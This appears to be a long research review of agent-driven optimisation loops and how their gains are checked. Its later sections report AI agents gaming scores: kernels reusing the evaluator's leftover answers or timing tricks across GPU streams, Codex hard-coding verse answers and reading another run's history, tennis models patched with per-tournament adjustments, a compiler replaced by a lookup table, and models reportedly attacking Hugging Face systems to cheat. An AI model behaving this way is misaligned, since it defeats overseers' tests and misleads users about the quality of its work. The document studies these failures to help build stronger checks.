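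About 120 experiments led to 93 commits. gu-log's *Simon Willison's Notes* (2026) gives the raw figures:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and rendering time (microseconds) | 7,469 | 3,534 | −53% |
| Objects created in memory | 62,620 | 24,530 | −61% |

The reported "53% faster" means 53% less time, or about 2.1 times the speed. Most of the saving came from parsing, which took 61% less time, while rendering took 20% less.

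The edits were small. One replaced a general pattern-matching tool with a search for single bytes, which cut parsing time by about 12%. Another stored the numbers 0 to 999 as text in advance, which avoided creating 267 objects each time the benchmark rendered its pages.

Lütke's announcement, quoted in Shopify's account of the project, called the result "probably somewhat overfit". The stored numbers could have contributed to this, because they help themes that print many small numbers but do little for others. Timing the final version on several themes the loop had not used would have measured the overfitting.

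In a Hacker News thread, one commenter thought the optimisations were so basic that a performance engineer would find them in a day or two, and Willison guessed that the model fees were at most a few hundred dollars. If both are right, the loop saved some money on a job that people already knew how to do, though nobody had done all of it in 20 years of work on Liquid.

### What reviewers found, and whether Shopify merged it

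In April, an outside contributor repeated part of the measurement and confirmed the gain there. jg-rp (2026), in *Another template tokenizer implementation*, timed the tokenizer, the code that splits a template into pieces. The released version completed 2,658 runs a second and Lütke's completed 4,567, so the time per run fell by 42%.

The result also depends on whether people run Ruby with YJIT, an optional part of Ruby that compiles code while it runs. These timings used YJIT. Without it, jg-rp's own tokenizer beat the older method from version 5.6.0, but Lütke's did not. With YJIT, jg-rp's tokenizer was 12% faster than Lütke's.

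cpakman (2026), in *Performance*, proposed a more cautious version of the same idea. It changed three places in the parser, put each optimisation in a separate commit that Shopify could undo, and returned to the old code for unusual input. It took 7,045 microseconds against 7,983 for the main version, a much smaller gain than Lütke's. Even so, a review by several agents found three parsing errors in it, such as misreading a tag name that contained a hyphen. Those errors were in cpakman's draft, but Lütke's version also replaces pattern matching with code that reads bytes one at a time, so it runs a similar risk in many more places.

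Commenters in another Hacker News thread worried about bugs across 93 commits. One, who had long worked on optimisation, said that not every 50% speedup is worth pursuing, because some are hard to turn into robust production code.

Shopify had apparently not merged Lütke's changes by early April. RubyGems' *liquid 5.13.0* (2026) dates version 5.12.0 to 18 March, within a week of his announcement. The list of changes at ecosyste.ms does not include his. In April, jg-rp timed Lütke's version separately from 5.12.0, and the main version in cpakman's tests still created 60,811 objects, close to the 62,620 from before Lütke's changes. Version 5.13.0 was released on 29 June and may contain some of his changes.

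Merging the changes might have done little for Shopify's own stores. Lütke's loop had optimised the public Ruby version of Liquid, but Shopify (2026), describing a later rewrite of its storefront software, mentions that the storefront's Liquid engine was already written in Rust, a faster language.

### A faster build with missing files

A Shopify engineer whose team maintains Polaris, the company's library of interface components, describes using a loop to speed up its build. The build took 19.1 seconds and delayed every automated check. A single prompt to make it faster produced code that did not build, so the engineer set up a loop that kept each change that made the build faster.

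The build time fell by 65%. Some of the saving came from removing real waste. The build for visual tests ran the full packaging process, then passed the job to a tool that compiled everything again from the source. Another step processed all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. But the loop also produced what the engineer calls "ugly hacks", such as removing a lot of files, which the engineer threw away by hand. A test checking that the finished build contained every expected file would have rejected them automatically. The account doesn't show how much of the 65% came from the hacks.

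Shopify's staff now share autoresearch wins in an internal channel, including unit tests that run 300 times faster, but the channel does not show how many loops failed. One commenter in the thread with Willison had used a loop to speed up a code-indexing tool from 86 to 2,000 files a second, but had not used it in production and admitted that the loop might have "secretly" broken something.

### File compression: an exact test

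In *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, Smith (2026) chose file compression because its rules are simple. A smaller output is better, decompression must restore the original exactly, and neither compression nor decompression may take more than 300 seconds per file. Smith wrote the project in Rust, whose type checks stopped the agent from changing how other code calls the compression and decompression functions.

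The starting program copied its input unchanged. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then made ten rounds of changes at about $4 each, or about $40 in total. In the first round it wrote a version of LZSS, a standard compression method that replaces repeated text with a reference to its earlier appearance. It extended that method in the other nine rounds. Smith cleared the agent's memory before each round and approved its plans without editing them.

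The score was the total size of all the compressed files divided by their total original size, which favours large files. If the samples were one 150 MB video and ten 1 MB texts, shrinking the video by 4% would save 6 MB, while halving all ten texts would save 5 MB. Smith considered averaging the files' individual percentages instead, which would favour the texts.

A compression program can overfit even if it must restore every file exactly. It could store copies of the sample files, compress each one to a single number, and still pass. Smith included files of random data, which a program can't shrink unless it stores copies of them, and reserved new files for a final comparison with standard tools.

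### A large model from disk: an inexact test

Dan Woods used a loop on the harder problem of running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on a laptop with 48 GB of memory. The model takes up 209 GB. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A computer can therefore leave the experts on disk and load the ones it needs.

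Woods gave Claude Code a 2023 Apple paper on this technique and had it run 90 experiments. *Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro* (2026) gives the resulting speed as 5.74 tokens a second. The speed depends mainly on how much data the laptop reads from disk, and the program reduced that in two ways that also change the model's answers. It used 4 experts per token in each layer instead of 10 and stored the experts' weights in 2 bits each, which shrank the model to 120 GB. Together, these changes cut the expert data read per token to roughly a quarter.

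The paper, mostly written by Claude, reported that 2-bit quality was "indistinguishable" from 4-bit in its evaluations. Willison pointed out that it described those evaluations in little detail. Woods then found that the 2-bit version broke tool calling, the model's ability to use other programs, and returned to 4 bits. codekk's *flash-moe* lists the 4-bit version's speed as 4.36 tokens a second, so about a quarter of the earlier speed came from a change that broke tool calling.

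The change from 10 experts to 4 remained. *Your SSD Is the New GPU* raises the more practical doubt that a 30-billion-parameter model held entirely in memory might do better work at 25 tokens a second. Giving both models the same tasks would test this directly.

Willison reports that other people have run the same model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second, and a trillion-parameter model on a laptop at about 1.7. These results confirm that streaming from disk works, but they don't measure how much quality the model loses with Woods's settings.

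### Software in production

Google had larger results in 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported three speedups from the system described at the start:

| Software | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Measurements after deployment matched the simulator |
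| Matrix multiplication used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average | Half of the input sizes kept out of the search |
| FlashAttention, a step in running language models | 32% faster in one configuration | Random inputs, then review by human experts |

The data-centre result is the most convincing because Google measured it on real machines. The second result shows that a large local gain can have a small overall effect. The 23% speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the optimised part took up about a twentieth of that total. At Google's scale, 1% is still a lot of money. Outsiders can't repeat these measurements without Google's machines and workloads.

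Shopify's rewrite of its storefront software in 2026 was much larger than any of these projects. Agents translated millions of lines of Ruby into Rust in about 90 days. Shopify saved examples of the Ruby version's behaviour, which it calls specs, and checked every change against them. The number of specs the Rust version passed doubled ten times, from 20 to roughly 20,000. The Rust version then served tens of billions of requests a day over Black Friday with half the processor use and half the median response time.

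A loop that edits one file and keeps only faster versions would have struggled to produce Shopify's Rust program. Shopify's engineers had already cut delays by more than 20% through months of tuning, and the remaining delay was spread thinly across the Ruby code. A half-finished Rust version fails most tests and saves no time, so the loop would discard it. Shopify's agents first had to match the old behaviour, and were scored on the number of specs passed, which could rise long before the new program was usable.

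### How many timings does a 1% speedup need?

Suppose a program's running time varies by 2% (one standard deviation) between identical runs, and an agent proposes 100 edits that have no effect on speed. If the loop times each edit once, the luckiest will look about 5% faster (2% × 2.5, by the formula for selection luck), and a real 1% speedup would be hard to distinguish from the false ones.

Repeating each measurement reduces the noise. The earlier rule of 8 × (noise / speedup)² runs would still miss a real speedup about half the time. A more general rule is

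```
runs = 2 × (a + b)² × (noise / speedup)²
```

Here a is how many standard errors the measured speedup must exceed before the loop accepts it. The value of b sets the chance of accepting a real speedup. It is 0 for a 50% chance and 0.84 for 80%. For 2% noise and a 1% speedup:

| Test | a | b | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, 50% chance of detecting the speedup | 2 | 0 | 32 |
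| One edit, 80% chance | 1.96 | 0.84 | 63 |
| 100 edits, 80% chance, and at most a 5% chance of any false gain | 3.29 | 0.84 | 137 |

Running 100 edits 137 times each takes 13,700 runs, or about 38 hours if a run lasts ten seconds. Running each edit 20 times, then taking about 80 new timings of each of the best five, reduces this to roughly 2,500 runs. However, an edit that really makes the code 1% faster will reach the final five only about 70% of the time.

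Reducing the noise is often more efficient than adding runs. Halving the noise cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter. jg-rp's 20-second benchmarks varied by about 0.1%, and if separate runs agreed that closely, one run of each version would be enough. Counting the objects a program creates also gives almost noise-free results, though creating fewer objects doesn't always make a program faster.

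Noise can't explain Liquid's 53% gain in speed, but some of the smallest of the 93 commits might have seemed to help only because of noise. Those commits would add code to maintain without making Liquid faster.

Repeating a measurement does not remove an error that is the same in every run. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, found that irrelevant details such as the order in which a program's files were linked could change whether an optimisation seemed to help. These details change where code sits in memory, and code runs faster in some positions than in others. To average this out, an engineer has to vary the arrangement between runs. Alternating the old and new versions also helps, because any slowdown as the computer heats up then affects both.

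### Speedups that vanished

Code for graphics processors (GPUs) has produced the largest false gains. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. The company reported that these kernels were often 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel, reported to be about 150 times faster, was about three times slower.

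Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way around the correctness check. The evaluator computed the right answer first and left it in memory. A kernel could then skip the computation, request a block of memory and return whatever was already there, which was sometimes the right answer. Overwriting that memory before running the kernel prevents this.

Another false gain came from how the code was timed. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at once. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found that their model had learned to put work on extra streams while the evaluator timed only the main one, so the clock stopped before the work had finished. The evaluator can prevent this by waiting for every stream to finish before stopping the clock.

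The first version of that paper reported an average speedup of 17.7 times, which a later version lowered to 3.12. The median in the later version was 1.42, so a few very large gains raised even the corrected average.

Running these kernels a thousand times would have shown the same false speedups, because the flaw affected every run. An engineer can often spot the problem by calculating how long the GPU would need just to read the input and write the output, since a kernel that finishes sooner can't be doing the full computation.

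### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Researchers met the same problem earlier in automated program repair. A repair system starts with a program that fails at least one test and tries edits until every test passes. GenProg, a well-known system from around 2010, did this with genetic programming.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the results of GenProg, an automated program repair tool. GenProg had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. Only 18 of those 55 had a patch that passed the tests when the researchers ran them properly, partly because some of the original test scripts checked only that a program exited without an error, not that its output was correct. GenProg had produced correct patches for just two bugs.

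Most of the wrong patches deleted functionality. For example, if a program crashes while checking whether an order is valid, deleting the check stops the crash but lets invalid orders through. If no test includes an invalid order, the patch passes. Qi and colleagues built a system that could only remove functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

Language models write far better patches, but passing the tests still doesn't prove that a patch is correct. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took patches that had passed the tests for a benchmark of real software issues, ran the projects' full test suites on them, and found that 7.8% failed.

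Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would reject many patches that pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches written by agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the issue.

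METR also showed the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The figure of one half accounts for this strictness. The comparison still disadvantages the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

Mikhail Parakhin, a Shopify executive, told Latent Space that AI can bring more bugs into production even if models write cleaner code on average than people do, because teams produce more code. A team that writes three times as much code with half as many bugs per line ends up with 50% more bugs. Parakhin recommends spending more on reviewing code than on generating it.

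### What stronger checks add

**Randomly generated inputs** cover cases that nobody thought to write tests for. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, about 3,000 random inputs have a 95% chance of triggering it. They would probably miss a bug that affects one input in a million, which would still cause 1,000 errors a day in a service that handles a billion daily requests. The inputs also have to resemble real ones. Random characters almost never form a valid Liquid template, so a useful generator has to build templates from parts of the language, including oddities such as hyphens in tag names.

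**A reference version** of the program supplies the right answer for each random input. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 bugs in compilers that people had used for years. Comparing a program only with its old version can't reveal a bug that both versions share, but that is acceptable when the aim is just to make the program faster.

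**Unseen workloads** test the speed gain instead of the output. In *pigzpp with agents* (2026), Claude and GPT each rewrote pigz, a compression tool, in a single session without a scored loop. Both versions could exchange files with the standard tool gzip. These are their speeds relative to the original:

| | Fastest setting | Middle setting | Smallest-file setting | Decompression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
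| Claude's version | 34% faster | About equal | About 7% slower | About 43% slower |
| GPT's version | Within 5% | Within 5% | Within 5% | Within 5% |

Claude's version would have looked like a clear success in a benchmark of only the fastest setting. GPT's version matched the original because it was mostly a wrapper that called the old C code. The compatibility tests couldn't detect that, since the old code's answers were correct.

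**Machine-checked proof** can cover every possible input. A person states exactly what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms each step of a proof that the program does it. Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose central parts have such a proof. In six years of processor time, they found no wrong results from the proven parts, but they did find errors in parts the proof did not cover.

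A proof guarantees only what its statement includes. For Smith's program, the statement would be that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The starting version satisfies that statement even though it just copied its input and compressed nothing.

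## When does an agent raise the score without doing the task?

An agent is most likely to exploit the test when it can't easily find more ways to do the task better and the test offers an easier way to raise the score. Raising the score this way is score gaming, which researchers often call reward hacking.

Score gaming differs from selection luck because the edit itself exploits the test. Timing a program again can show that its first result was lucky, but a program that has stored the test's answers will score just as well the next time.

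### Four kinds of score gaming

Some kinds are easier to expose with a holdout than others:

| Kind | Example | Would a holdout expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | A program stores the answers to the search questions | Yes, because the holdout has different questions |
| Use of test data | An agent trains a model on the test set | Only if the agent can't reach the holdout too |
| Special cases for the test | A forecasting model has a separate rule for each event in the test | Yes, if the holdout covers other events |
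| Changes to the scoring | An agent edits the evaluator to report its best run instead of the average | Only if an unchanged evaluator scores the holdout |

*Aligning Autoresearch* describes machine-learning research agents that trained on the test set, reported only their best run, made up result files, or swapped the required model for an easier one. The false kernel speedups in the previous section were also score gaming.

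In all six of Wahi's test suites, agents scored 100% when they could open old result files and 35% to 89% when they couldn't.

### Two agents and the same Quran recordings

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compares how two agents behaved in the same loop. The task came from software that helps people memorise the Quran. A user recites to a bot, and a speech-recognition program transcribes the recording. The agents had to write a program that identifies the verses in the transcript, splits it by verse, and rejects recordings that are not recitation.

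The metric added the error rates for these three jobs, so lower was better. The starting program rejected every recording and scored 2.0. Claude Code (using Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's coding agent Codex (using GPT-5.5) had three runs each. Each run could last up to 30 trials or one hour, whichever came first.

The first study had no holdout set. Its loop scored every candidate on the same 258 recordings, and after each trial a report listed the correct verse numbers for the recordings the program got wrong.

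| Run | Error | Trials | Lines of code | Verse numbers written into the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.088 | 13 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.085 | 12 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.062 | 13 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.006 | 30 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.010 | 16 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.005 | 22 | 486 | 41 |

Claude Code's mean error was 0.078 and Codex's was 0.007, but much of Codex's lead came from memorised answers. All six runs found the same general method, which standardises the spelling, looks for short matching phrases and then aligns the text with the verses. After 13 trials, Codex's errors were between 0.026 and 0.044, only modestly better than Claude Code's final results.

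Codex then wrote special cases for the recordings that its program still got wrong. One program linked a single garbled transcript directly to its verse number. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 trials and refused to write rules for individual recordings.

The count may slightly overstate the memorisation because the researchers counted every verse number in the code, including any with a legitimate use. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the official answers, which had an error of about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels.

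### What happened with a holdout

Askarbekuly and colleagues then ran a second study, again with three runs per agent. They made four changes:

- They used 151 recordings as search data and kept 107 as a holdout.
- The failure report no longer gave the correct verse numbers.
- The instructions told both agents about the holdout and warned that memorised answers would not help on it.
- Each run started from a fresh copy of the project, with no access to other runs.

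The last change came after Codex read another run's unfinished solution through the project's shared version history. Claude Code had also saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Nobody had forbidden either action. The researchers discarded the Codex run and started it again.

Codex's new programs contained no memorised verse numbers:

| Run | Error on search data | Error on holdout | Holdout error without the rejection part |
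|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

On identifying and splitting verses, Codex had a mean holdout error of 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Based on the first study, the researchers had expected Claude Code to do better. Codex had found a good general method, but the researchers couldn't see how good it was because Codex had also memorised answers.

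The full metric gives the opposite ranking, with a mean of 0.251 for Codex and 0.121 for Claude Code. The holdout had only two recordings that weren't recitation, so accepting one of them added 0.5 to Codex 2's error. Neither ranking is secure with only three runs per agent, and the two agents' best runs were almost equal.

The researchers made all four changes at once, so the study can't show which of them stopped the memorisation. Either removing the correct verse numbers from the report or adding the warning about the holdout might have been enough on its own. In the conclusion, the researchers credit "one paragraph of disclosure", but they correctly write in an earlier section that the design can't separate the causes. Testing every combination of the four changes, with three runs per agent, would take 96 runs. Repeating the second study with and without the warning would be a smaller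 first step.

A collaborator also ran two other coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, three times each with the second set-up. None of their programs contained memorised answers for individual recordings. Nobody ran these tools with the first set-up, so they might not have memorised answers there either.

In the real application, the best program has since replaced the hand-built one, which the team had developed over months. The new program's holdout error was 0.079, against 0.760 for the old one. The old program wrongly accepted one recording, which added 0.5 to its error. Without the rejection part, the errors are 0.079 and 0.26, still a large improvement.

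The comparison isn't entirely fair to either program. The team had never optimised the old program for this metric, but they had tuned it on about 20 of the 258 recordings. They also used the holdout scores to choose the new program, which makes its result look slightly better than it is.

### The tennis loop

*How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026) describes a loop that made real progress before it began gaming the score. Codex agents edited a model that predicted the winners of professional tennis matches. The model was trained on about 245,000 past matches, and the loop scored it on 942 recent ones.

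The metric was ROC-AUC, averaged over the men's and women's tours. It measures how well a model's probabilities separate wins from losses. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0.

| Trials | Main changes | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.7454 |
| 1–11 | Separate settings for men and women, models for surfaces such as clay, data on recent form | 0.7609 |
| 12–29 | Little progress at first, then separate models for ever smaller groups of matches, including single tournaments | 0.7910 |
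| 30–33 | Fixed adjustments to the predicted probabilities | 0.8523 |

The early changes made sense for tennis. For example, some players are much better on clay than on grass, and the men's and women's data differ in quality. Oak considers the whole gain of 0.0155 real, but part of it may be luck, because the loop used the same 942 matches to choose the changes and to measure the gain. By a standard formula, a score on so few matches has a standard error of about 0.017, though two versions of one model share much of that noise. After Oak fixed the loop, about 200 further agent runs raised the score from 0.7449 to 0.7611, which suggests that a legitimate gain of roughly this size was possible.

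The models for single tournaments were harder to judge. Each new model had a plausible explanation, because tournaments differ in climate and playing conditions. But Oak estimates that the Delray Beach model's apparent success was based on perhaps five test matches.

In the last four trials, the agents added code that raised or lowered the model's probabilities after it made its predictions. The size of each adjustment depended on the tournament and sometimes the round. By the end there were 122 adjustments, one of which applied to perhaps two matches. The adjustments corrected the model's mistakes on the test matches, but there was no reason to expect them to improve predictions at later tournaments.

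Oak noticed the problem because the gains grew after a long plateau, when they would normally shrink. Trial 30 gained 0.0212, more than the first 11 trials combined. Oak investigated when the score reached 0.8523, and a review by another model, Claude Opus, identified the adjustments as the cause.

In the code that Oak published, the agents' adjustments are special cases for the test, written into the model's prediction step. Scoring the model on later matches would have exposed them. Oak instead describes the agents as rewriting the referee, because they could edit the file that held the scoring code, and the remedy was to move that code into a locked evaluator. A locked evaluator would have given the adjustments the same high score.

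### How often do agents game visible tests?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem on larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a description of the program and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check whether those features work together.

For a database, one visible test might combine two tables and another might group the results. A hidden test would do both in one query. The description already requires this, so a correct program should pass both the visible and the hidden tests. The benchmark measures the gap between the two pass rates.

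Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, Codex was supposed to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, but it wrote a 2,900-line table of stored results for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier candidate in the same search was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

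Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't use columns from a combined table. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but a program like this is better described as unfinished. The gap therefore measures how much visible tests overstate quality, not how often agents game them.

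*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked for gaming more directly by giving agents 154 hard programming problems, with the test answers and test script in a folder the agents could read and edit. The researchers kept some test cases hidden and classified the results using model judges, a check for edited test files and human review.

In nine of the problems, the tests contained errors or accepted only one of several correct answers. These are the shares of problems on which each agent wrote test answers into its program:

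| Agent | 145 clear problems | 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22% |

The last column is based on only four, three and two problems, so it is weak evidence of which agent is worst. But all three agents gamed the faulty problems far more often than the clear ones. Claude Code also submitted partial solutions to 21% of the clear problems, such as a program that handled small inputs correctly but always returned zero for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these separately because they could be an honest best effort.

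Three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed every visible and hidden test because the hidden cases came from the same limited set as the visible ones. Some programs with stored answers failed the visible tests, so a study that examines only successful runs will miss them.

Model judges did well on these short programs, but long research runs are harder to check. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested judges on 169 transcripts that contained gaming. In the typical transcript, one of 264 commands was part of the gaming. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73% of the gaming commands in each transcript, so counts that rely on model judges may be too low.

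### Do newer models do it less?

Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench. In EvilGenie, which now includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, newer models did not game less overall, though the rate of gaming fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues warn that a fixed set of problems can make newer models look more honest, because a model has less reason to cheat on problems it can solve and may still cheat on harder ones.

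The most recent models in these studies did much better than the ones just before them. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined how agents had passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software issues. For each model, they counted the tasks on which at least one passing attempt had deliberately gamed the test:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with gaming |
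|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Fable 5.1 gamed tasks less often than Fable 5 partly because it failed 13 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, 12 of which Fable 5 had gamed. But on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 gamed 24 and Fable 5.1 gamed four, so those failures don't explain most of the improvement.

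The test conditions may also explain some of the fall. Most of the gaming consisted of finding the official solution in a project's version history, and the researchers did not make sure that every model had the same access to that history or to the internet, so they don't credit the fall to better training. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaming rate also fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra, from 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's rate rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1, but that is a change from one task to two.

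Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, compares several studies and finds no consistent link between a model's ability and how often it cheats. The studies also measure different things. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), all of its tasks can be passed honestly, whereas those in ImpossibleBench cannot. Rogero reports that some models that behaved well on Reward Hacking Benchmark's standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

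The software around a model also affects how often an agent games the score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote the program controlling a research agent. On GPU tasks not used in the search, the agent's gaming rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for a version designed by people. The search never measured gaming, and the study doesn't identify which rewrites reduced it.

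### Is the agent or the test at fault?

In the Quran study, both the choice of agent and the test affected whether answers were memorised. Claude Code and Codex had the same test and instructions, but only Codex memorised answers. It stopped when the researchers changed the set-up.

The argument for blaming the test is strongest when nobody had ruled out the behaviour, or when honest work could hardly pass. The first Quran instructions did not forbid memorised answers. Some of EvilGenie's faulty problems accepted only one arbitrary answer out of several correct ones, which made them almost impossible to pass honestly. Oak also blames the set-up of the tennis loop, because the agents did what the loop rewarded.

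Weak tests can also mislead people who supervise their agents. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler had passed a well-known suite of more than 900 programs, but it scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Most failures came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected. The earlier suite contained only valid programs, so neither Claude nor its supervisor had been testing whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

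If the test is at fault, the person running the loop has to fix it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of repair. The first is to change a score that rewards the wrong thing. In a boat-racing game, an agent earned 20% more points than human players by circling a lagoon and hitting targets that kept reappearing, without finishing the race, so the score should reward finishing. The second is to remove access the agent shouldn't have, as with Wahi's old result files, when the score itself is reasonable.

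The case for calling a pass gaming is stronger when the agent knows that its method is unacceptable. Luo and colleagues call a pass deliberate gaming only if the record shows how the agent exploited the test, that it knowingly chose to do so, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. They do not count a pass by an agent that put its tests in the wrong file, because the grader should have caught the mistake.

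Asking an agent not to cheat has worked in some tests and failed in others. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR in which an agent cheated in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking it to use only the methods the designer intended raised it to 95%. But in *Aligning Autoresearch*, agents running GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely gamed the score when the instructions forbade it. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models obey such instructions better. A clear rule is still worth including, because it removes any doubt about what the user wanted.

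Some behaviour can't be blamed on a badly written test. Rogero describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. No reasonable reading of a task permits that, and users can't be expected to prevent it by writing better instructions.

If the agent is at fault, its developer has to change how the model behaves. Users can choose another agent, but they usually can't retrain the one they have. They also can't close every gap in a test. When Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a hidden test file, they left a second copy elsewhere, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts.

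Rogero notes that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so a model that successfully cheats on its training tasks becomes more likely to cheat later. To produce a more honest agent, its developer also has to fix the tests used to train it.

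## What happens when a loop runs for hundreds of steps?

A loop usually finds its biggest improvements early. After that, it tends to try variations on the same few ideas, and its score becomes a less reliable measure of real progress. In the most detailed study of long runs, less than half of the gain after 300 steps carried over to other tests.

### Two changes that help only together

Autoresearch's rule of keeping only immediate improvements makes it a greedy search. Suppose its best model scores 0.990, and the agent has two ideas: doubling the model's width and halving the batch size. These are the scores (invented, and lower is better):

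| | Same batch size | Half the batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Same width | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Double width | 0.994 | 0.983 |

The wider model trains slowly, so it gets too few weight adjustments in five minutes. Halving the batch size allows more adjustments, but on the narrow model it mainly makes each one noisier. A greedy loop that tries each change alone discards both, so it never reaches 0.983.

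An agent can make both changes in one edit if it suspects they belong together, but testing every pair would take too long. Thirty ideas make 435 pairs, which autoresearch would need about 36 hours to test. With more hardware, an agent can test several combinations at the same time. When SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave an agent 16 GPUs, the agent began testing them in grids of 10 to 13. It ran about 910 trials in eight hours and lowered val_bpb by 2.9%. Karpathy's overnight session lowered it by 2.8% with 126 trials, though the comparison is rough because the hardware differed.

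### Searches that keep several candidates

Other searches avoid the trap by keeping candidates other than the current best. Beam search keeps the top few and edits all of them. Evolutionary search, as in AlphaEvolve, keeps a larger population, and tree search, as in Google's ERA, can return to any earlier candidate. In the example, a beam of two would keep the 0.992 version and could double its width in the next round. However, all three methods use trials on worse candidates, most of which never lead to a better one.

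That drawback can cancel out the benefit. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, using the same language model and 100 trials per run, and scored each run's winner on held-out data. Autoresearch improved results by an average of 0.192 of each metric's full range, and the best tree search by 0.193. The other four agents, which included tree and evolutionary searches, averaged between 0.132 and 0.178.

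Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small edits often helped and sixth of seven where they rarely did. The researchers' own agent, also among the seven, starts as a greedy search and switches to several branches when progress stops. It led with an average of 0.208, but its lead is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The researchers also divided the tasks into two groups only after seeing the results, so the evidence for switching is modest.

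Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, also found that no method was best on every task. They gave four kinds of search 500 trials on each of 12 programming tasks and measured the best score so far, averaged over the run, which rewards fast progress. Of the four, beam search did best, with 0.718. A method that gave more trials to searches that were still improving and restarted stalled ones reached 0.780. Picking the best of the four for each task in hindsight would have given 0.784. The greedy method ran 64 separate searches in parallel, so the study doesn't show how a single greedy search would compare.

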